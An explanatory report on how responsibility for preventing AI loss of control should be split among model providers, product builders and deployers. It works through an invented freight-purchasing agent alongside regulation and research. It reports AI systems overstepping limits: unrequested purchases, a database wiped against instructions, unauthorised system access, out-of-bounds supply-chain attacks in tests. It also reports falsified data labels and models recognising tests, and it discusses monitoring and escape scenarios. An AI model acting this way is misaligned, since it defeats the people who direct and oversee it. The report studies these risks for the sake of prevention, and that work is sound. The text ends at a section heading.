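# Who Is Responsible for Preventing AI Loss of Control: Model Providers or Deployers

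## What losing control of an AI model means, and who supplies and runs one

In the study and regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control is a situation in which the people responsible for an AI system can no longer reliably direct, change or stop it. The phrase has moved from research papers into law. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice, a voluntary text that companies can use to show they comply with the EU AI Act. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) that September. Both include loss of control among the risks that companies training the most capable models have to manage.

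The companies that train AI models seldom run them in the places where they are used. A hospital or a freight firm usually buys a product that another company has built on a model, then connects it to its own records and accounts. When the product does something nobody wanted, several organisations have contributed, and they differ in what they could have known and prevented. Lawmakers can put the duty of prevention on the company that trained the model or the organisation that uses it, or divide it between them. The choice depends on what each organisation does and on what counts as losing control.

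### From the trained model to the warehouse

An invented case shows the usual arrangement. Lindqvist AI, a Californian company, trains a large language model and sells access to it over the internet. Customers send requests to Lindqvist's servers and receive answers, but they never receive the model itself. Tarbox Software builds a purchasing agent on that model. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to work towards a goal without a person dictating each step. Dunmore Freight, a logistics firm in Rotterdam, subscribes to Tarbox's product to keep its warehouses stocked with packaging, tyres and spare parts.

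The agent reads Dunmore's stock records, requests quotations by email, places orders on sellers' websites and pays with a company card that has a monthly limit of €200,000. Dunmore allows it to buy from forty approved suppliers, and a purchasing manager must approve any order over €5,000. Tarbox's code enforces the €5,000 limit by blocking larger orders until the manager clicks a button, but nothing limits the number of orders in a day. The supplier restriction is weaker because it appears only in the written instructions the model receives with each task, and the agent's mailbox and browser can reach any seller on the internet. Dunmore has a contract with Tarbox, and Tarbox has one with Lindqvist, but Dunmore and Lindqvist have no contract with each other.

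| Role | In the example | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Lindqvist AI | The weights, the training data, its own test results, the servers that answer every request |
| System provider | Tarbox Software | The product code, the standing instructions to the model, the connections to outside tools |
| Deployer | Dunmore Freight | The credentials (passwords, card details), the stock records, the working environment, the choice of tasks |
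| End user | Dunmore's purchasing manager | Day-to-day instructions and approvals |
| Host | The cloud company whose computers Tarbox rents | The machines on which the product runs |
| Tool suppliers | The email service, the card issuer, the sellers' websites | The services through which the agent acts, with whatever checks they apply |

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and whoever holds them can run, alter or copy it. Some companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If Lindqvist had released one, Tarbox or Dunmore could run it on its own machines, and Lindqvist would have no part in the daily running.

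The role names come mostly from the EU AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider is a body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer is a body that uses an AI system under its own authority. Lindqvist and Tarbox are therefore both providers, one of a model and one of a system. Legislators distinguished models from systems for legal certainty, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 97* page. A general-purpose model can go into many different products, and customers use those products.

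The line between provider and deployer is less clear than it looks in the table. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that a provider can be a company that "has" a system developed, but the Act doesn't specify how involved a customer must be to qualify. If Dunmore had commissioned a custom agent from Tarbox and put it into service under the Dunmore name, Dunmore might well be a provider.

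The meaning of "deployer" varies between these texts. In SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so Lindqvist is the company that deploys. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study of four regulatory systems by lawyers in London, use "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts a model to a particular purpose. Under their definition, Tarbox is the deployer and Dunmore is the "user". They find the Act's vocabulary unhelpful because it gives the middle firm no name of its own. They also add a party that the Act's definitions of provider and deployer leave out, the recipient, who is affected by the system's action without having taken part in it. A tyre seller who ships goods in response to a mistaken order is a recipient.

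### How much has to go wrong

The Code of Practice defines loss of control as risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a ...". The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, which reproduces the text, lists possible sources of these risks, including misalignment with human intent, self-replication, deception and resistance to changes in the model's goals. Under the definition, losing any one of the three abilities is enough. "Reliably direct" sets a low bar, which Dunmore's agent would meet by buying once from a seller that isn't on the list.

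SB 53 sets a much higher threshold. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a frontier model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but only where a single incident could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. The enacted text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not define "control", "evading" or "user". On a plain reading, evading either the developer or the user is enough to satisfy the phrase. If the purchasing manager suspends the agent and it keeps buying through a browser session it had already opened, it has evaded its user, even if Lindqvist could still refuse its requests. That would still not be a catastrophic risk unless it could contribute to harm on the scale the definition requires. The statute sets a lower threshold for reporting: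 loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury is a "critical safety incident" even if only one person is hurt. A runaway purchasing agent that only empties an account meets neither test.

Other definitions would classify the same event differently. The International AI Safety Report, written by experts from many countries, reserves "loss of control" for systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", which excludes the Dunmore case as long as Lindqvist can cut the agent off. A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 uses a broader definition, which covers a system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found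 no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and urged governments to agree on a shared definition.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the testing and research organisation Apollo Research, sorted loss-of-control outcomes into three grades. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate a monetary cost. They based the grades on where these scenarios fell on two scales, severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun).

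- **Deviation** is an event that causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. OpenAI's agent Operator, which a user had told only to find the cheapest option, went ahead and made the purchase without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to get consent first.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. In a published scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks human administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually pull the systems offline, the AI resists removal, and recovery is slow.
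- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as an event can be, and permanent. Four of the 12 scenarios belong here, all of them ending in human extinction, one from Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 work on AI systems that seek power.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure they adapted from a 2011 US government risk assessment. They argue that deviations are not loss of control proper, partly because no concrete scenario in the literature fell below the line. That is rather weak evidence, since people who write scenarios about AI disasters tend to choose severe outcomes. Their plot also uses the same estimate of economic damage for both scales, so persistence adds no information of its own. Their argument from the Code's text is better. The Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, and such risks must have a significant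 impact on the EU market that can spread at scale, which a single unwanted purchase does not have.

But a model has many buyers. If the tendency behind one unwanted purchase is present in every product that runs on the same model, the harm adds up across thousands of firms, each of which can see only its own share. Counting incidents one at a time misses this combined harm. The Code can account for it, because its list of risk sources includes the number of businesses and end users a model has. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse, and that it can be hard to say when control was lost.

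### Misuse and ordinary malfunction

Misuse occurs when a person directs a model to a harmful end and the model complies. The model is still under control, but the wrong person controls it, or someone controls it for the wrong purpose. For example, a Dunmore employee who has the agent order laptops for his own flat is stealing, and the agent is following his instructions. The Code separates misuse from loss of control by listing cyber offence and weapons risks, where much of the worry is about malicious actors, apart from loss of control. In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislators likewise attributed catastrophic risks to "both malicious uses and malfunctions".

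Some cases are only partly loss of control. A dishonest seller might hide text in a quotation that makes Dunmore's agent order from him. Dunmore has then lost control of its agent, but the seller has gained some, so the system is not outside everyone's control and there is a culprit to pursue. When deciding who should have prevented it, though, the event looks much like loss of control, because the answer depends on why a stranger's email could steer the agent at all.

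Loss of control differs from ordinary malfunction in whether people can correct the problem. Say the agent misreads a pack size and orders a hundred boxes of tape when Dunmore wanted one. The manager cancels the order and corrects the instruction, and the next order is right. The system made a mistake, but people still direct it. It becomes loss of control when the correction doesn't work, or when the damage happens faster than people can correct it. Malfunction is better understood as one possible cause of loss of control, which is how Stix and colleagues treat it. They distinguish misalignment, roughly a system pursuing something that the people responsible for it did not intend, from what they call pure malfunctions, which they argue would still occur occasionally even if researchers solved misalignment completely.

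### What a system can do, tends to do, can reach and may do

The terms capability and propensity help describe where an unwanted action comes from. A capability is what a system can do under ideal conditions, with the best prompting and enough resources. A propensity is what it tends to do in real use. Lindqvist's model may be able to lie to a seller about a rival's price during a negotiation, but hardly ever do so. Testing for a capability is little help in measuring a propensity, and vice versa. The Code's list of worrying propensities includes misalignment with human intent, "lawlessness" (acting without reasonable regard to legal duties) and colluding with other AI systems.

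Affordances are the tools and resources that a system can reach, such as Dunmore's mailbox, browser and card. Permissions are the actions that someone has authorised it to take with them. The two can easily differ. Stix and colleagues give the example of a system that can open and read a social media site but has no permission to post. The Dunmore agent's permissions and affordances match for large orders, because Tarbox's code stops the purchase. For unapproved sellers, the agent has no permission to buy but has everything it needs to do so, and only the model's propensity to follow instructions prevents it. Operator also had the means but not the permission to make its unrequested purchase. The same was true in another deviation that Stix and colleagues describe, in which a coding system wiped a company's live database after explicit instructions to change nothing.

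Lindqvist trains the model, which determines most of its capabilities and shapes its propensities. Tarbox and Dunmore together set its affordances and permissions. Stix and colleagues recommend working on affordances, permissions and the setting in which a system runs, because researchers do not agree on which capabilities and propensities lead to loss of control, or at what level. They accept that an agent with less access is also less useful. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the same work, adds that an advanced system might widen its own access beyond what its operators intended. The limits that Tarbox and Dunmore set would then depend on the model.

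### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose that one weekend the agent finds every approved supplier out of tyres, so it places thirty orders of €4,900 each with an unknown seller. The tyres never arrive, and Dunmore loses €147,000. "Who is responsible?" can then mean four different things.

Responsibility can mean having a duty under regulation. This duty exists before anything goes wrong, and a public authority enforces it. A company can breach it without harming anyone. Under SB 53, for example, Lindqvist would have to publish how it manages catastrophic risks even if no tyres went missing. A customer like Dunmore can also lose money even if the company complies fully.

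Liability determines who must compensate whom after harm has happened, and a court decides it if the parties cannot agree. A contract term is narrower because the parties write it themselves and it usually binds only them. Tarbox's terms might limit any refund to a year's subscription, which would change who bears the €147,000 but not who could have stopped the orders. Lindqvist has no contract with Dunmore, so it has made Dunmore no promises.

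Moral blame depends on what people knew and what they could have done. Reed and colleagues argue that no one in a chain like this one has all the relevant knowledge. The developer knows the model's failure modes but not its uses, the firm in the middle is often smaller and less technically able, and the business that uses the product knows its own work but perhaps not the defects that others found upstream. They conclude that putting the full burden on one party does not match where moral responsibility lies and makes that party answerable for things it did not know about or control. They would keep the business using the product primarily responsible and give the others duties according to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. Microsoft, a large supplier of cloud and AI services, funded their work, though their proposal to bring suppliers within regulation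 does little to favour it.

Employers have always been responsible for staff whose mistakes they could not foresee, and an agent could be treated as another member of staff. Reed and colleagues object that agents are less predictable than employees, and that nobody can get a reliable account of why an agent acted as it did. Their argument is persuasive about blame but less so about who pays. The law sometimes makes a business pay for harm that was nobody's fault, so Dunmore, which chose the agent and profits from it, could owe compensation to a third party without having done anything wrong.

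## What each party can do to keep a model under control

Reed and colleagues would assign duties based partly on each company's ability to prevent harm. Lindqvist, Tarbox and Dunmore could each have taken steps to prevent the thirty tyre orders that the other two could not. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes registering AI systems, describes a product built on another company's model as a stack of layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of what it did. Different parties hold rights in different layers, and recording one party as the owner of the finished system does not in itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control. The means of prevention run from training to shutdown, roughly in order of use.

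### Before release

A company that trains a model can clean its training data and train it to refuse certain requests. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), gives both as examples of safety mitigations. Only Lindqvist can do this to the model that Tarbox buys. It could train the model to stop and report back when no permitted seller has stock. That would have helped Lindqvist's other customers as well as Dunmore, where only the model's tendency to follow instructions kept it to the forty suppliers. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that it is more reliable to deal with some risks once, in the model. One of their examples is the risk that an agent might reproduce sensitive training data, which each downstream developer would otherwise have to guard against separately. But training makes a behaviour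 rarer without ruling it out, as Operator's unrequested purchase showed.

All three companies can run tests, but they can't all test the same things. Lindqvist can examine the model directly, with its safeguards on or off, and can invite independent evaluators. Tarbox can test its agent through Lindqvist's interface, and Dunmore can run a trial with a dummy card. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of expert opinion, found that between 62% and 87% of respondents, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce it, and 98% thought such audits were technically feasible.

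Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a provider can't fully anticipate risks that appear only when a model runs in a specific combination of agent, tools and place. The Code therefore requires providers to test models with tools attached. Lindqvist could build a mock purchasing agent and find that it turns to unlisted sellers when the listed ones run out of stock, although a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. However, Lindqvist could not find out that Tarbox's code would limit the size of each order but not the number of orders.

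The next decision is whether to release the model. Under the Code, a provider defines levels of risk, mostly by what a model can do, adds a safety margin, and proceeds only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. It can also start with a small group of vetted users. Only Lindqvist can make this decision, and it would almost certainly have released this model, since the Code covers risks to the whole EU market, not tyre purchases. Tarbox and Dunmore make narrower decisions of the same kind. Tarbox could have sold a version that fills a basket and leaves payment to a person, and Dunmore could have insisted on one. A person would then have had to approve each of the thirty payments to an unknown seller, but Dunmore would have lost much of the convenience it was paying for.

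Lindqvist also has to protect the weights from thieves and from its own staff. If someone took a copy, or the model copied itself elsewhere, that copy could run without Lindqvist's filters and Lindqvist could not switch it off. Tarbox and Dunmore have no part in this because they never hold the weights. Weight security would not have stopped the tyre orders, but Lindqvist's later controls depend on it. The Code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, presumably because a thief would gain little.

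### While the model runs on the provider's servers

Every request from Dunmore's agent passes through Lindqvist's servers, so Lindqvist can filter what goes in and what comes out. It can also look for patterns across many customers if it keeps the data long enough. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began keeping customers' traffic for 30 days with Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange separately and then discarding it is not enough. The same reasoning applies to an agent that nobody is misusing, because each of Dunmore's thirty tyre orders looks like an ordinary purchase on its own.

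Lindqvist had the information to notice the violations. The supplier list goes to the model with every task, so Lindqvist's servers received both the rule and the requests that broke it. But providers usually monitor for other things. Anthropic's automated systems, for example, look for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. Checking thousands of customers' purchasing rules would be a different job, and many customers would not want their provider to do it.

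Anthropic has since divided the work with its customers, under an arrangement it announced in September 2026. Customers can keep the activity logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's systems scan a rolling window of that traffic and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff decide what they mean. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier. The split makes sense for a case like Dunmore's, because only Dunmore knows whether it wanted those tyres. But unless customers report back, the company able to retrain the model may never learn that a warning was right.

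A company needs to see many deployments to recognise a wider problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven warning signs, including deception, resistance to shutdown and acquiring resources beyond a system's limits, and grades the evidence for them from level 0 to level 5. Isolated incidents in real use are level 2, and several incidents with a consistent pattern across different deployments are level 3. Dunmore can see what its own agent did, but it can't tell which of these two levels applies.

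The provider's last resort is to withdraw access. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all its customers, on the day it received a US government directive barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The case did not involve loss of control, but a provider could withdraw access in the same way if it did. Access through Anthropic's own platforms returned on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. A provider can stop a model quickly, but customers who had done nothing wrong lost these two for almost three weeks. The European Commission has also had the power to demand recalls since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of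 the Code of Practice* (2025).

Lindqvist could instead cut off Tarbox alone. That would stop the agents of all Tarbox's customers, because Lindqvist deals with Tarbox and may not be able to pick out Dunmore's requests. Cutting Tarbox off on the Sunday morning would prevent the remaining orders but not cancel the earlier ones. Lindqvist would also need a reason to act, and nobody at Dunmore or Tarbox had noticed a problem.

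### In the product and at the customer's site

Tarbox decides which rules to enforce in code and which to give the model only as instructions. If the code had checked the seller against the supplier list before each payment, none of the thirty orders would have gone through, whatever the model tried to do. A limit of three orders a day would have kept the weekend's loss to €29,400. Lindqvist can't write these checks because it doesn't design the product, and Dunmore can adjust only the settings that Tarbox provides.

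Tarbox and Dunmore share control of tool access, since Tarbox offers the connections and Dunmore switches them on. An agent that buys from forty suppliers needs access to their ordering pages, but not a browser that can open any website.

Dunmore's card had a monthly limit of €200,000, which covered the whole €147,000. A limit of €50,000 would have allowed ten orders, worth €49,000, and blocked the eleventh. The card issuer applies this control, so it works even if Tarbox's code is faulty and the model ignores every instruction. Similarly, a password that lets the agent read stock records but not change them limits the damage without relying on the agent.

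Isolation means running an agent on a machine or network closed off from everything its task doesn't require. Dunmore, Tarbox and the cloud host can all help isolate an agent. Here, isolation would have kept the agent away from Dunmore's payroll but not from the tyre seller, because a purchasing agent has to connect to outside sellers. Model providers also need isolation, since they run their models in training and testing before anyone else does. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

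Human approval requires Tarbox to build the approval step and Dunmore to supply a person with the time and knowledge to use it. The thirty orders were each just under the manager's threshold, so they never reached her. If the threshold had applied to the day's total, she would have seen the second order. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of open research problems, says more generally that oversight of an agent has to cover its whole sequence of actions and decisions. However, more approvals could mean less careful review. Reed and colleagues warn that people who approve an AI's suggestions may stop exercising judgement, and a manager who clicks through sixty requests a day is a weak safeguard.

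Someone has to know about a problem to stop it, and logs can help them find out, though logging alone stops nothing. Lindqvist's logs record requests and answers, Tarbox's record what the agent did with its tools, and Dunmore's bank and stock records show what it paid and what arrived. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, records cannot support regulatory oversight or a finding of liability unless they show who controlled each part of a workflow, what evidence was available and when someone could have intervened. Dunmore would need Tarbox's logs even to establish that the agent had seen the supplier list.

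Lindqvist can refuse requests, Tarbox can stop the agent, and Dunmore can suspend it in the product or cancel the card. Cancelling the card is the most dependable way to stop the spending because it doesn't rely on the software that has gone wrong, but it doesn't stop the agent from sending emails. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* lists as open research questions who has the authority to suspend an agent's approval and how that changes when the agent gets an update or new tools.

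| Means | Lindqvist (model provider) | Tarbox (system provider) | Dunmore (deployer) | Effect on the thirty tyre orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes | Only through fine-tuning, if Lindqvist offers it | No | Makes them less likely |
| Testing before use | The model itself | The agent, through the interface | A trial with a dummy card | Might reveal the tendency |
| Release decision | For the model | For the product | Whether to adopt it | Prevents them if a person makes every payment |
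| Security of the weights | Yes | No | No | None |
| Monitoring | All traffic on its servers | Its own product's traffic | Its own agent, and any warnings it receives | Could catch them partway |
| Withdrawal of access | For Tarbox or for everyone | For Dunmore | Can stop using the product | Prevents later orders |
| Product design | No | Yes | Settings only | Prevents all, if the code enforces the supplier list |
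| Tool access | No | Offers tools | Chooses tools | Prevents all, without the open browser |
| Credentials | No | Safeguards any it stores | Issues and limits them | Caps the loss |
| Isolation | On its own systems | Yes | Yes | None |
| Human approval | No | Builds the step | Supplies the person | Prevents all but the first, if the threshold covers daily totals |
| Logging | Requests and answers | Tool use | Payments and deliveries | Earlier discovery |
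| Shutdown | Refuses requests | Stops the agent | Suspends the agent, cancels the card | Prevents later orders |

### How the form of access changes the table

So far Tarbox has used Lindqvist's own servers, but many companies buy a model through a cloud reseller. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells access to several companies' models through a service called Bedrock. After a provider delivers a model, AWS copies the software into accounts that the provider cannot enter, so the provider cannot see the logs or the customers' prompts. If Tarbox bought Lindqvist's model this way, the reseller would take over the monitoring, and Lindqvist would have to go through the reseller to withdraw access.

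The details depend on contracts and can change quickly. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that customers had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days, and have people review them, to use the model on Bedrock. AWS's *Data retention* now states that AWS shares no content with model providers. For Claude Fable 5, AWS itself keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, as Anthropic's terms require. It keeps nothing for Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model.

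According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, eligible customers can also use Fable 5 with no data retention until the end of 2026, while Anthropic finishes its new arrangement. By Anthropic's reasoning, detection across sessions will be weaker for them until then. AWS can suspend a customer that breaks the terms or doesn't answer its questions, but it sends those questions to the account holder, which would be Tarbox, so Dunmore might not hear about them.

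Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The customer supplies examples to train an adapted version, which the provider or reseller usually hosts. If Tarbox fine-tuned Lindqvist's model on records of buyers who always found stock somewhere, the agent might become better at purchasing but less inclined to stop when the approved suppliers had no stock. Lindqvist's test results would describe the earlier version, and Tarbox might not have the staff to repeat the tests. Resellers can run some checks. An older version of AWS documentation mentions automated tests of whether a fine-tuned model's responses are consistent with the provider's licence terms, but those tests would be unlikely to detect a change in how the model treats a list of suppliers.

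With open weights, Lindqvist still influences training and testing and decides whether to release the model, but it can't monitor or withdraw copies that others have downloaded. The Code's requirement to secure the weights also ends on publication. Tarbox, as the company running the model, would gain some control because it could test the weights directly, keep the same version for years and monitor everything itself. It would also have to do all the work that Lindqvist did before.

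| Means | Provider's interface | Cloud reseller | Customer fine-tuning | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Provider decides | Provider decides | Customer can change the result | Anyone can change the result |
| Provider's tests | Describe the model in use | Describe the model in use | Describe the starting point | Describe the original release |
| Security of the weights | Provider | Provider and reseller | Whoever hosts the model | Ends on publication |
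| Monitoring | Provider | Reseller, depending on the model's terms | Whoever hosts the model | Whoever runs the copy |
| Withdrawal | Provider | Reseller, or provider through the reseller | Whoever hosts the model | Impossible for existing copies |
| Tools, credentials, approval | Tarbox and Dunmore | Tarbox and Dunmore | Tarbox and Dunmore | Tarbox and Dunmore |

The last row is the same for every form of access, which is a good reason to take those controls seriously.

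### Limiting the setting without solving alignment

Nobody has a general way to prevent misalignment, but Stix and colleagues argue that people can reduce the risk of losing control without one. They accept that a framework based on capabilities and propensities would be ideal, but researchers disagree about which ones matter, including whether a system must be able to copy itself to be dangerous. Some capabilities might also be dangerous only in combination, which thresholds for single capabilities usually miss.

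They propose instead limiting a system's deployment context (what it is for and where it runs), affordances and permissions. An AI system that transcribes old documents in a military archive and one that selects targets both run in a military environment, but their risks are very different. They call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and could spread before anyone intervened, because of complexity or lack of time. Their initial list of such contexts includes critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

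For each affordance, they recommend considering whether the task needs it, what actions it makes possible and what harm could follow. The model should have only the permissions the task needs, a rule computer security specialists call least privilege. They also recommend repeating the review at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

This approach suits the Dunmore case well. A warehouse that orders tyres is not a high-stakes context, but its agent doesn't need an open browser or permission to spend €147,000 in a weekend. Removing either would have prevented most or all of the loss, even if nobody knew why the model went to an unknown seller. For an agent like this one, Stix and colleagues are right that the remedy is available now and doesn't require expensive research.

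Stix and colleagues' advice to consider every action that an affordance makes possible is harder to apply. The list of actions for a mailbox has no obvious end, and its length depends on the model. An agent that writes persuasive emails can do far more with a mailbox than one that can only fill in order forms. Applying the advice therefore requires estimating the model's capabilities, and the framework was supposed to avoid that uncertainty. Tight limits can also prevent useful work. If every approved supplier has run out of tyres, a tightly restricted agent can't order them elsewhere, and Dunmore's lorries stand idle until Monday. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to loosen such limits as models improve, and they accept that a more advanced system might persuade people to give it more access. In their theoretical model of the future, most paths on which such systems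 are widely used eventually lead to a loss of control. They give no probabilities, so that conclusion rests on their assumptions about progress and pressure.

The framework also assigns some of the work to model providers. It lists AI research as a high-stakes context, and there the deployer is often the model provider. When Lindqvist uses an unreleased model to write code for its successor, Lindqvist sets the affordances and permissions, and no customer is involved. For products such as Dunmore's, these limits protect only the deployments where someone has set them properly.

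### An invented calculation

The importance of that last condition is easier to see with numbers. The figures here are invented. Suppose 10,000 organisations use agents built on the same model, and in each deployment there is a 1% chance per year that the model attempts to leave its limits. Barriers such as restricted tools and approval steps fail to stop 5% of attempts. The expected number of escapes in a year is

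10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5.

Now 90% of deployers improve their barriers so that only 0.5% of attempts get through, while the rest still let through 5%. If the 100 attempts are spread evenly, the 90 at careful organisations lead to 0.45 escapes and the ten at careless ones lead to 0.5, for a total of 0.95. If the provider instead trains the model to make a tenth as many attempts and the deployers change nothing, ten attempts at a 5% failure rate lead to 0.5 escapes. The provider's change prevents more escapes than improvements at 9,000 organisations because it also reduces attempts at the 1,000 that did nothing.

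Attempts may not be spread evenly, though. Careless organisations are likely to give agents wider access, vaguer instructions and longer unsupervised tasks, which could make attempts more common. In the extreme case, all 100 attempts occur in the careless 10% of deployments, and the careful deployers' improvements prevent none of them.

| Expected escapes per year | Attempts spread evenly | All attempts at careless deployers |
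|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 5 | 5 |
| 90% of deployers improve their barriers | 0.95 | 5 |
| Provider cuts attempts tenfold | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.095 | 0.5 |

Two safeguards are independent when the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. Their failure rates can be multiplied across all deployments only if they are independent, and this multiplication gives the figure of 0.095 for the combined measures in the even case. When the deployments with the most attempts also have the weakest barriers, the safeguards fail together, and the average quality of the barriers is a poor predictor of the number of escapes.

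The provider's improvement also has a correlation problem, because every deployment uses the same model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the new training doesn't work outside the laboratory. The expected number of escapes is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.95, the same as the careful deployers achieved when attempts were spread evenly. But if the training fails, it fails at all 10,000 organisations at once, and the expected number goes back to five. Good barriers at most deployers would bring that down to 0.95, provided that attempts were spread evenly. This is the best reason to want both kinds of safeguard, even when one looks better on average.

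Barriers can also fail together. If a thousand firms use Tarbox's agent, they share any flaw in Tarbox's code, however careful each firm is. A more capable model could make barriers less effective for all customers as soon as they switch to it. The calculation also counts every escape equally, though an agent that disrupts a power grid does far more harm than one that overspends on tyres. A realistic version would have to account for the context in which each agent is deployed.

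In the table's worst case, further improvement by the careful 90% achieves nothing, so the gains have to come from the model or the careless 10%. Careless customers are unlikely to improve their own settings, but companies like Tarbox can set the limits in code before delivery. If that cut barrier failure to 0.5% in the careless deployments too, the 100 attempts would lead to 0.5 escapes, the same result as the provider's tenfold reduction. This would work only if customers couldn't simply switch the limits off.

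## What a deployer can find out about how a model will behave

The calculation above assumed a 1% chance per year that a model tries to leave its limits. Before buying the agent, Dunmore would want the real figure, or at least some idea of how often the model ignores a supplier list that exists only in its instructions. One argument for making model providers responsible is that their customers can't find this out. Rare behaviour shows up only over many trials, trials differ from real use, and a model may recognise a trial and behave differently because of it. Customers also see what a model produces but not its weights, its training records or, often, its full reasoning. Lindqvist faces the first three problems too, so the argument depends on how much better placed Lindqvist is than Dunmore to find out how the model will behave.

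### How many trials it takes

Suppose Tarbox builds a mock weekend in which every approved supplier has run out of tyres. It runs the agent through that weekend 300 times, and the agent never buys from an unlisted seller. If the agent breaks the rule with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

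(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

This works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. With 300 trials and no failures, the bound is 1%, so Tarbox can rule out failure rates above 1% but not below it.

| True failure rate | Chance that 300 trials show no failure | Clean trials needed to rule the rate out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Almost zero | 30 |
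| 1 in 100 | 5% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 30,000 |

The lower rates matter because an agent acts so often. If Dunmore's agent makes 50 purchases a day, or 18,250 a year, a failure rate of one in 1,000 means about 18 failures a year. At that rate, Tarbox would probably have seen no failures in 300 trials.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research gave GPT-6 Astra, the company's leading model, a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. A customer who ran that task ten times would have only about a 1% chance of seeing no falsification from Sol, but one who ran it 300 times would have a 60% chance of seeing none from Astra. Small trials are therefore worth running, since a model already on sale can have a failure rate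 as high as Sol's, but they can't show that a better model is safe.

### When the trial differs from the work

The 3/n bound applies only to the conditions tested. Apollo ran another 20,000 trials of the labelling task with prompts that explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, and Astra falsified nothing. The bound for those conditions is 0.015%, less than a tenth of the rate Apollo measured without the explanation. If a customer had tested only the longer prompts, their bound would not have applied to prompts without the explanation.

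The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Astra was just as sensitive to wording. AISI set it difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network where someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Astra sometimes responded with a supply-chain attack, slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The thirtyfold drop should encourage Tarbox, which writes the standing instructions, but a careless edit could undo it without anyone noticing.

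Moving a system to a new setting can have a similar effect. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how Anthropic let Claude run a small office shop, where it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. When Anthropic repeated the experiment months later with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, results in its own offices improved substantially. But at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The journalists presumably tried things that Anthropic's staff had not. Dunmore's agent also deals with strangers, including some who want its money.

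Trial results also go out of date. If Lindqvist replaces the model or Tarbox rewrites the instructions, the 300 clean trials will have been run on a product that Dunmore no longer uses.

### Models that recognise a test

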